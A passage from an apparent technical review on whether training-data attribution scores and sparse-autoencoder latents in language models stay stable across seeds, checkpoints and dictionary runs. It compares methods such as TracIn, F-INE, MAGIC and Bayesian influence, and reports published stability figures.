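The methods whose scores agreed best across runs weren't the most useful. K and Søgaard poisoned some training examples and checked which methods could find them. Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos were among the worst, even though both were fairly stable. They recommend averaging scores over several model states to get an expected influence, and averaged TracIn did best on both datasets.

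An average score can still be very uncertain. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, therefore treated each attribution as a random variable and tested whether its mean differed from zero by more than noise would explain. They used 150 training and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, and 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, so they could examine every pair of training and test images. In the main experiments, they trained ten models with each training image and ten without it, and took the last five checkpoints from each model.

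The average p-value for leave-one-out retraining was 0.33 on the digits and 0.69 on the photographs when the initial weights varied, and 0.03 and 0.49 when the initial weights were fixed and the batches varied. The initial weights therefore added more noise than the batches did. More complex models were also noisier. When the batches varied, the average p-value on the digits was 0.03 for a two-layer network, 0.37 for a three-layer one and 0.79 for a vision transformer, even though the last two had about the same number of trainable parameters.

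These p-values are more useful for comparing conditions than as literal probabilities. If no training image had any influence, p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5. Averages of 0.69 and 0.79 suggest that the test is too cautious. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues used the same random draws to train with and without an image, but estimated the noise from all combinations of runs, including those with different draws.

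When the initial weights varied, Grad-Cos had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, compared with 0.33 for real retraining. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as overconfidence, because an estimate should not be much more certain than the effect it estimates. In the same setting, no method's average score correlated with the average leave-one-out effect, but the scores did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on the image. This fits Grosse and colleagues' interpretation that an influence score describes an adjustment to the finished model rather than a new training run.

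In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found a small share of image pairs whose attribution exceeded the noise from retraining. They advise using attribution only for those pairs, so an analyst has to retrain the model several times to find out which scores are worth reporting.

### Self-influence in language models

All of this evidence comes from flower measurements and images. In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) tested language models and got much more encouraging results, but they measured a different quantity, self-influence, which is the influence of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. A high value suggests the model had to memorise the example because the rest of the data didn't support it, so researchers use self-influence to find mislabelled or unusual data.

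Bejan and colleagues trained each of two models twice, changing the batch size, the data order and the seed for the initial weights together between runs. They fine-tuned LongT5-base, which has 220 million parameters, to answer questions, and they trained a translation model with 60 million parameters from scratch on web text. They computed scores with TracIn and ABIF, a form of influence function that uses only the directions of largest curvature.

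For LongT5, the rank correlation between the two runs was between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the method and the layers included, and the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 78% to 88%. For the translation model, the correlation was between 0.73 and 0.90 and the overlap between 41% and 65%. Bejan and colleagues attribute the lower overlap to the very noisy web data. Training the translation model from scratch may also have contributed, since two fine-tuning runs normally start from the same pretrained weights.

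The formula explains why self-influence should be steadier. When the target is the loss on the document itself, $a_i = b_i$, and the size of the score is

$$\sum_i \frac{b_i^2}{h_i + \lambda}.$$

Every term is positive, so the terms can't cancel. The sum mostly reflects the size of the document's gradient, and a mislabeled document is likely to have a large gradient whatever the seed. ABIF also leaves out the directions with little curvature, which are the most sensitive to small changes. None of this helps much with ordinary attribution, where the target and the document differ and the terms can cancel.

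In LongT5, the choice of weights also affected how stable the scores were. ABIF scores from the last layers had a correlation of 0.93 between runs, compared with 0.78 for the first layers. The translation model had no such gap. Scores for a single component, such as those Chen and colleagues compute, could therefore be more or less stable than scores for the whole model, depending on where the component is.

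Grouping the training data may also make scores more stable, though the only numbers come from models for tables, not text. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) attributes the behaviour of such models to synthetic training tasks and reports how stable the attributions are across seeds and checkpoints. Adding up the scores of tasks from the same generating mechanism, instead of scoring each task individually, raises the stability score from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions and from 0.80 to 0.84 for TracIn. Interchangeable tasks can change order within a group without affecting the group's total.

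### Influence as a change in a distribution

Two more recent methods build the randomness of training into the definition of influence. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence through a hypothesis test. Suppose someone trains many models, half with a document and half without, and shows an observer one model's loss on a test example. If the observer can tell which half the model came from, the document is influential.

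The observer needs a threshold for the loss. Let $\alpha$ be the rate of false alarms at that threshold, $\beta$ the rate of misses, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The influence is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta).$$

If both error rates are 16%, $\mu$ is about 2, which corresponds to two bell curves with centres two standard deviations apart. If the observer can only guess, $\mu$ is 0.

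Panda and colleagues also point out that randomness can make a ranking ambiguous. Suppose removing one document always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so the average effect is the same. Removing the first is safer for somebody who will retrain once, but somebody who trains many models and keeps the best would prefer to remove the second. They argue that training consists of so many small steps that the two distributions approach bell curves, which makes the single number $\mu$ enough to rank documents.

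Training hundreds of models for each document is impractical, so F-INE uses a single training run. At many points in the run, it compares the test example's gradient with the gradients of a random batch that includes the document and of one that doesn't. This produces two sets of similarities, which replace the two sets of losses. The algorithm computes $\mu$ at many thresholds and keeps the value furthest from zero.

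Panda and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They added biased instructions about Joe Biden or abortion to the fine-tuning data and trained with three seeds. They compared F-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. For each training example, they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its score across the three runs divided by the absolute value of the mean. Averaged over the dataset, this coefficient was 64% lower for F-INE than for LESS. F-INE also placed more than 60% of the biased instructions about Biden in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS.

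The 64% improvement is hard to interpret because the coefficient of variation becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, as it is likely to be for many LESS scores. F-INE keeps the most extreme $\mu$ from many thresholds, so its scores will rarely be near zero, and this may explain some of the improvement. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The better detection of biased instructions is stronger evidence that the scores are useful. There is also a gap between the definition and the algorithm, because variation within one run need not match variation between runs with different seeds.

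*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition of influence. Training on a dataset with every possible seed produces a distribution of models, and a document's influence is the change in that distribution when the document is left out. The analyst can measure this change as, for example, a shift in the average output, an increase in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

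These choices can change which training data appear influential. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing the next point barely moved the average but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, whose removal was predicted to change mainly the variance, and they confirmed this by retraining.

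Their theoretical result concerns the standard influence function, whose usual derivation needs a single best set of parameters. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows a document's effect through every step of training. In a simplified version where each step uses the whole dataset with learning rate $\eta$, and $r_t$ is the change in the parameters at step $t$ per unit of extra weight on document $z$, the rule is

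$$r_{t+1} = (\mathbf{I} - \eta H_t)\, r_t - \eta \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

Here $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the earlier change, dampened or amplified by the rest of the data, and the second is the new change from the document. With a single parameter, a curvature of 4, a document gradient of −2 and a learning rate of 0.1, this becomes $r_{t+1} = 0.6\,r_t + 0.2$. Starting from zero, the values are 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and so on, approaching 0.5, which equals $-H^{-1}\nabla L$. If the target rises by 3 per unit of the parameter, the score is 1.5, as in the one-parameter example for the ordinary formula.

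Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version for training in random batches. If the learning rate shrinks suitably and the run settles into a local minimum, which doesn't have to be unique, the unrolled effect converges to the influence function at that minimum plus a part in directions where the loss is flat. In a small regression experiment, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions contributed very little. Language models usually stop training before they reach a minimum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the same agreement for them.

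On this view, the score from one seed predicts how the model trained with that seed would have shifted, and an analyst needs scores from several seeds to see how the distribution shifts. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution so little that it takes many runs to detect the difference.

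### Estimation error or real differences between models

Whether seed dependence is a fault in the score depends on what the score should estimate. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends deciding on that target before judging any approximation. Suppose a document raises the log-probability of a sentence by 3 units in half of all runs and lowers it by 1 unit in the other half. The average effect is 1, which is wrong for every individual model. A perfect method for explaining individual models would correctly disagree across seeds, reporting 3 for some and −1 for others.

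Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give the clearest account of this distinction. Let $f(w)$ be a model's output after training on a dataset with weights $w$, and $\hat f(w)$ the output that an attribution method predicts. If the seed is random, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(w)].$$

A better method can reduce the first term. The second is variation between seeds, which no method can predict from the data alone. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore distinguish between predicting the average retrained model and what they call single-model attribution. Single-model attribution fixes the initial weights, the data order and all other random choices, so the variance term is zero and a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

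MAGIC computes the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to every training example's weight by working backwards through the entire training run. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared the actual losses with those MAGIC predicted. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters fine-tuned on instructions, and close to 1 for GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data.

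Once the seed is fixed, a training run can depend on its data in a precise and predictable way. If exact scores for two seeds disagree, the disagreement reflects a real difference between the two models. Averaging exact scores over many seeds would give the effect on the average model, but the effect on one particular model can't be recovered from the average, however precisely it is known.

In the same tests, EK-FAC, the approximation that Chen and colleagues use for attention heads, correlated only weakly with the actual losses, and for Gemma-2B the existing methods did no better than guessing. This is a somewhat harsh test of EK-FAC, which doesn't aim to predict a full retraining. Still, when EK-FAC scores differ between two seeds, some of the difference may be real, but a large part could be approximation error that varies with the model. To separate the two, a researcher would need both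 exact and EK-FAC scores for the same target over several seeds.

Leave-one-out retraining is not a perfect reference for single models either. Removing an example slightly changes every later training step, and an unstable run can amplify these changes into a large but haphazard change in the result. MAGIC works only if training is smooth, which roughly means that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles the effect. Many standard training setups are not smooth. Part of the disagreement that K and Søgaard found could therefore reflect this amplification more than the influence of the removed example.

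Exact scores also take a lot of compute, about three to five times as much per target as training the model. Attributing 100 targets would therefore take the compute of 300 to 500 training runs. If the training isn't smooth, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, but the method then can't attribute anything to data from those steps. That would be a serious problem for studying induction heads in Pythia, because the formation window that Chen and colleagues analysed begins at step 0 for three of the four models.

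Which of the two questions to ask depends on the use. An auditor explaining why a released model behaves as it does needs the effect on that model. A developer who plans to remove some documents and retrain with a new seed needs the average effect, and preferably its spread. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges AI researchers to study training dynamics, criticizes attribution work for often confusing the two. The retraining experiments by Chen and colleagues kept the original seed and data order, so they address the single-model question.

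The distinction also affects how researchers should evaluate new methods. They often compare a method's predicted outputs with those of retrained models. The linear datamodeling score, which Ilyas and Engstrom also use, summarises this comparison as a rank correlation. If retraining uses new seeds, noise limits how high the correlation can go. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also points out that agreement with noisy retraining results doesn't guarantee that a method will be better at finding relevant documents.

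For language models, most of the direct evidence on seeds comes from fine-tuning. The exception is the translation model of Bejan and colleagues, which had only 60 million parameters and was used to measure self-influence. The runs with 8 billion parameters used three seeds, but only for fine-tuning, and MAGIC's language experiments measured accuracy with a fixed seed. We still know little about how much ordinary influence scores change when a large language model is pretrained again.

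### The choice of checkpoint

Scores can change just as much within a single run. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that a document's influence depends on what the model is learning at the time and can change sign.

Lee and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, and training on the dog example helps it learn the sparrow. Later, when it has to separate mammals from birds, the dog example makes the sparrow harder to learn. They confirmed this pattern by retraining the network, leaving out one example at a time, and tracking the loss. When they removed examples only for short periods, the removal had the largest effect during the stage when the estimated influence peaked.

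To measure influence at any checkpoint, they use a Bayesian influence function, which avoids the inverse Hessian. It samples many parameter settings close to the checkpoint and computes

$$I_{\text{Bayes}}(z, f) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z, \theta),\, f(\theta)\big).$$

If $f$ is the loss on a test example, and the two losses tend to be low in the same settings, the score is negative and the document is helpful.

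This formula predicts a spike in influence when the model moves from one stage to the next. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the sampled settings still belongs to the old stage and the rest to the new one. The difference between the stages adds

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta L(z)\,\Delta f$$

to the covariance, where $\Delta L(z)$ and $\Delta f$ are the differences in average loss between the stages. If the document's loss falls by 1 and the test loss by 2, this term is 0.5 when the settings are evenly divided, but only 0.18 when 90% of them belong to one stage. The spike is largest for the documents whose loss changes most in the transition.

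Lee and colleagues found similar patterns in Pythia language models. The influence between tokens that continue an earlier pattern rose for about 30,000 steps, starting around step 128, and then declined, which roughly matches the development of induction heads. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon had the opposite effect. In a separate small language model, giving extra weight to repeated patterns sped up the formation of induction heads much more when done as the heads began to form than when done earlier.

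A ranking from the final checkpoint can therefore miss documents that mattered at an earlier stage. Adding up scores over the whole run, as TracIn does, can also miss them because positive and negative scores cancel. A document that helps by 5 units early on and hurts by 5 units later has a total of zero, although it may have been essential at the earlier stage.

Checkpoints also complicate comparisons between seeds. If an induction head forms at step 800 in one run and at step 1,000 in another, the checkpoints from step 900 capture different stages of the head's development, and their influence scores could disagree even if both models learn from the same documents in the same way. An analyst could reduce this problem by matching checkpoints by the head's induction score instead of by step number.

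## How features and components differ between runs

To compare a latent or neuron across two runs, an analyst first has to find its counterpart in the other run, which may not exist. The method depends on what changed between the runs. If two dictionaries were trained on the same language model's activations, their latents are directions in the same space and can be compared by angle. Language models trained with different seeds have different activations, so the same direction need not represent the same thing in both.

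### Matching latents between dictionary runs

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most studies count two latents as a match if the cosine is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46° or less. Random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations usually have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.7 is far above chance. But 0.7 is still a loose standard for attribution, because the part of one direction perpendicular to the other can account for about half of its squared length.

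An analyst also needs a rule for forming pairs. Suppose run A has two latents, run B has two, and their cosines are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Nearest-neighbour matching links each latent in run A to its most similar latent in run B. A1 and A2 both match B1 with similarity above the 0.7 threshold, so all of run A reappears in run B. Matching from run B to run A gives a different result. B1 matches A1, but B2 has no match above the threshold, so only half of run B reappears in run A.

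One-to-one matching doesn't allow two latents to have the same counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Here, A1–B1 and A2–B2 add up to 1.15 and the alternative pairing to 1.10, so the algorithm matches A2 to B2, but that pair falls below the threshold and is rejected. A third rule keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, which leaves just A1–B1.

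The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching matters if one run splits a feature that the other keeps whole. If A1 represents LaTeX in general, A2 represents LaTeX equations, and B1 covers both, nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, while one-to-one matching counts A2 as missing. Such cases seem to be uncommon. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbour matching with the Hungarian algorithm, which matches one-to-one, the two sets of matched latents were nearly the same (Jaccard index 0.978).

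Each latent also has an encoder and a decoder direction, and either one can be similar between runs when the other is not. Paulo and Belrose matched latents between runs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. Latents with the same counterpart in both matchings had an average cosine of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33. They count a latent as shared only if it has the same counterpart in both matchings and both cosines are at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoders.

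The encoder and decoder matchings can agree on a pair of latents that represent different features, so the cosine threshold is also needed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens from the same model, Gemma-2-2B. For an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the two matchings chose the same counterpart for 67% of latents, but only 2% also had cosines above 0.7. In one poorly aligned pair, from an SAE with an L1 penalty, a latent for the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions was matched to one for mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. An analyst who accepted that pair would be comparing the training documents for two different features.

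Influence scores usually target a latent's activation, but two latents with a high decoder cosine don't necessarily activate on the same text. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether they do for TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. For latents with a match in every run, activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of the match, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidate in the other run. So decoder cosine seems to identify the right counterpart for latents that reappear.

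Two latents that activate together could still affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore compares the effect of removing a latent with the effect of removing its match, and recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have a high cosine. In DINOv2, a vision model, a larger share of pairs passed at layer 11 than at layer 6.

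### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. By the strict definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. About 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of having a match in each of the other runs, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would have had no match in any of them. Some latents must therefore be far more likely to reappear than others, so the overall share can't reliably predict whether a particular latent will reappear.

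Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this probability for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) at layer 7 of GPT-2, and took one SAE as the anchor. If latent $i$ of the anchor has decoder direction $d_i$, and $d_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in run $k$, the estimated reappearance probability is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7 \right\}.$$

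The term in the sum is 1 if run $k$ contains a match and 0 otherwise, so a latent with a match in 76 of the 95 runs has $\hat p_i = 0.8$. The mean $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

They call a latent stable if its reappearance probability is at least 95% and unstable if that probability is at most 5%. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of the latents in this setting were stable and 10% unstable. Another of their tables lists 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setting, so differences of a few percentage points between such figures probably don't mean much.

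Lim and colleagues used a cruder version of the same measure on three dictionary runs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. The share of latents with a match in both other runs fell from 64% with 64 active latents per token ($K = 64$) to 3% with $K = 256$. Most latents in the $K = 256$ SAEs never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports the lowest figures. It counts mutual nearest neighbours in TopK SAEs on Gemma 3 and Llama models. At the same threshold of 0.7, two runs on the same model shared 1.1% to 3.9% of their latents.

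| Source | Activations | Latents | Rule | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feed-forward output | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one, one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward layer | 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder, nearest neighbour, average over 95 other runs | 75% |
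| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Decoder, nearest neighbour, both of two other runs | 64% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma 3 and Llama models | 8 times the model's width | Mutual nearest neighbours, one other run | 1–4% |

### Why the published figures differ

Some of the differences arise because the reported statistics measure different things. Paulo and Belrose's 42% can be compared with the mean reappearance probability of 75%, since both measure the share of latents that have a match in one other run. Their 35% is the share that never reappeared in eight attempts, so it is closer in meaning to the 8% to 10% that Gerasimov and colleagues call unstable. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match, which can only lower the share of latents counted as matching.

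A larger dictionary can also make features more or less stable between runs. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs on Pythia-160M. At layer 7 of that model's residual stream, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents rose from 6% with 16,384 latents to 47% with 65,536. At layer 4 of GPT-2, however, the same increase in dictionary size reduced the share from 22% to 9%.

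The model and the site also have mixed effects. Llama 3 8B had the least overlap among the models that Paulo and Belrose tested, but with 16,384 latents Gemma-2-2B had an unstable share of 0.5% to 4%, lower than GPT-2's share at most of the layers tested. Feed-forward SAEs overlapped more than residual-stream SAEs in GPT-2 but not in Pythia. No experiment changes these settings one at a time between the two papers, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the gap between 42% and 75%.

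*How Pruning Reshapes Features* attributes its very low rates to large dictionaries, which allow many equivalent ways to decompose the same activations. Dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-2 dictionary that averaged 75% was 21 times as wide as the model. The mutual rule also seems too small a change to explain the gap. Short training is another possible cause. For BatchTopK, a close variant of TopK, Ghosh and colleagues found that the share of latents recovered from their Gemma-2-2B reference rose from 2% to 29% when they trained on 50 million tokens instead of 5 million.

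These percentages may all be too high for someone who repeats the work from scratch. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained their SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the initial weights. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes the runs easier to match, and they haven't tested whether stable latents remain stable when the data order changes.

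### The type of SAE and the length of training

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE with 16,384 latents on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
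| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token, which makes almost no difference here. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of $K$, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

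The L1 penalty nearly eliminates unstable latents but worsens reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty, and they note that earlier studies of small L1 SAEs on GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents were shared. Anyone using these SAEs for attribution has to weigh this stability against the penalty's downward bias on activations. Within TopK, raising $K$ improves reconstruction but makes more latents unstable. JumpReLU with 93 active latents reconstructs as well as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents, so good reconstruction doesn't require as much instability as TopK produces.

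Training an SAE for longer reduces the share of unstable latents, but an analyst can't count on it to remove them all. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main type of SAE on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early on, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

### What unstable latents do

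Unstable latents in GPT-2 activate on about 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues removed either a set of random stable latents from the reconstruction or four times as many unstable ones, to allow for their lower activity. They put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured its next-token loss. Removing the stable latents worsened both the reconstruction and the loss much more than removing the unstable ones.

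Stable and unstable latents also tend to represent different kinds of text. When a language model described each latent, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable latents responded to words containing "cran" or starting with "Div", while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or to "no longer" and similar negations. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy.

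Latents for punctuation and formatting are also common among the unstable ones. The line-break feature that Chen and colleagues traced in Pythia-70M is about formatting, and their LaTeX feature is too, to some extent. Both may still be stable, since frequently active latents tend to reappear, but it would be worth measuring each feature's reappearance probability before relying on a list of the documents traced to it.

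A convincing description of a latent can't replace this measurement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from any document. Automatic descriptions of the SAEs' latents could still predict well which passages activated them, but the stable share collapsed across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Paulo and Belrose likewise found latents in Pythia-160M that had accurate descriptions but no counterpart in any other run.

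Transcoders are relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input, and many of their reproducible latents correspond to single neurons in the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that this was true of more than half of the latents shared between seeds in most of the settings tested on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. A dictionary with a million latents had only about 22,000 stable ones, and the layer has 20,480 neurons after accounting for sign. Making the dictionary larger therefore added few new reproducible targets.

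### Reproducible subspaces

A latent may fail to reappear because the other dictionary has nothing in that part of the activation space, or because the other dictionary covers it with different directions. In three dimensions, for example, one run might learn three perpendicular directions and another a rotated set, in which each direction has cosines of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 with the original three. Both sets span the same space, but no pair has a cosine as high as 0.7, so every latent would count as missing.

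Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2. They first measured how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, and $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

Directions spread evenly over $n$ dimensions have an effective rank of $n$. The unstable latents had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 81% for equally large sets of stable latents.

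They then tested whether the unstable latents occupy the same dimensions in every run. Let $P_a(r)$ be the projection onto the $r$ main dimensions of the unstable latents in run $a$, and $X_s$ the matrix of unstable directions in run $s$. The share of run $s$ that these dimensions capture is

$$\text{EV}_{a \to s}(r) = \frac{\|P_a(r)\, X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Averaged over all pairs of runs, the dimensions from one run captured the unstable latents of another almost as well as that run's own main dimensions did. The individual directions change between runs, but the subspace they span is largely the same.

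Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of them point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen features. When the researchers trained TopK SAEs on these activations with several seeds, the 80 generic features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true directions. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the latents learned for them spanned similar subspaces across seeds.

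However, rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 0.25. If a run spread 20 latents around the plane, nearly any direction in it would have one of them within 46°. Many of the latents must therefore point partly out of the plane or crowd together within it. The example shows that features packed into a few dimensions can produce unstable latents, but the process is more complicated than a choice between rotated axes.

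Gerasimov and colleagues say that this mechanism need not explain every unstable latent in a real model. The subspace in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. Its effective rank of 59% to 65% corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions, far too many to represent one recognisable feature such as LaTeX. An attribution to the whole subspace might be reproducible, but it would cover a large mixture of surface patterns.

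Evidence from Pythia-70M complicates this account. Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions of their own dictionary reappeared more often across runs, and that a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours was the best single predictor of its stability. They had expected the reverse, because an isolated latent should be easy for every run to find, while a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose different directions. Matched latents in crowded regions also activated on the same tokens more consistently than isolated ones, with median correlations of 0.95 for the most crowded tenth and 0.87 for the most isolated. This is evidence against the objection that crowded latents reappear more often simply because they have more candidates to match by accident.

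The crowding measure needs only one dictionary run, so it is practical for an analyst who can't do several. Combined with five other statistics from the same run, it separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. How often a latent activates, a common rule of thumb, scored only 0.61.

### Comparing separately trained models

Cosine similarity between feature directions stops being informative when the language model itself is retrained. Applying a rotation $Q$ to every residual-stream activation and adjusting all the weights to compensate would give a copy of the model with the same outputs, apart from details of normalisation. A feature with direction $d$ in the original would have direction $Qd$ in the copy, and the cosine between the two could be anything from −1 to 1. Models trained with different seeds aren't exact rotations of each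 other, but nothing in training keeps their directions aligned.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two independently trained language models of different designs. Each crosscoder latent has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for each model. For many latents active in both models, the two decoder directions had low cosine similarity, and for some it was close to −1.

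Researchers therefore compare what components do on the same text. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the activations of component $i$ in one model and component $j$ in another over a large set of tokens, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, their correlation is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}.$$

Correlating neurons' activations across two models doesn't depend on the coordinates of either model, but both models must split the text into the same tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) computed these correlations over 100 million tokens for five GPT-2 models trained from different random initial weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four.

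When a neuron is compared with tens of thousands of candidates, its best match can look good by chance. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, and subtracted the resulting correlation from the original one. If a neuron's best matches average 0.79 and the mixed neurons reach 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.59. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

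Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. A neuron that had a good match in one model usually had one in all four, so most of the remaining neurons didn't fail just because of chance in a single comparison.

The universal neurons are promising targets. They usually activate rarely but strongly, and most have a clear interpretation, such as words that begin with a certain letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up with five GPT-2 models, found that over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints and that removing them clearly raised the model's loss. Universal neurons also often have near-duplicates in the same model, so an analyst who picks the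 most correlated neuron in a second model may be choosing among several almost equivalent ones, each with its own weights and possibly its own influence scores.

Most of the evidence on SAE latents comes from models that differ in more than their seed. *Towards Universality* (2024) used the same correlation to match latents between Pythia and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The matches depend on which model one starts from, as they do in nearest-neighbour matching within one model. Lim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues that found that the overall spaces of SAE features are similar across models, especially in the middle layers. But the dictionary runs on GPT-2 show that similar spaces don't imply a counterpart for each latent.

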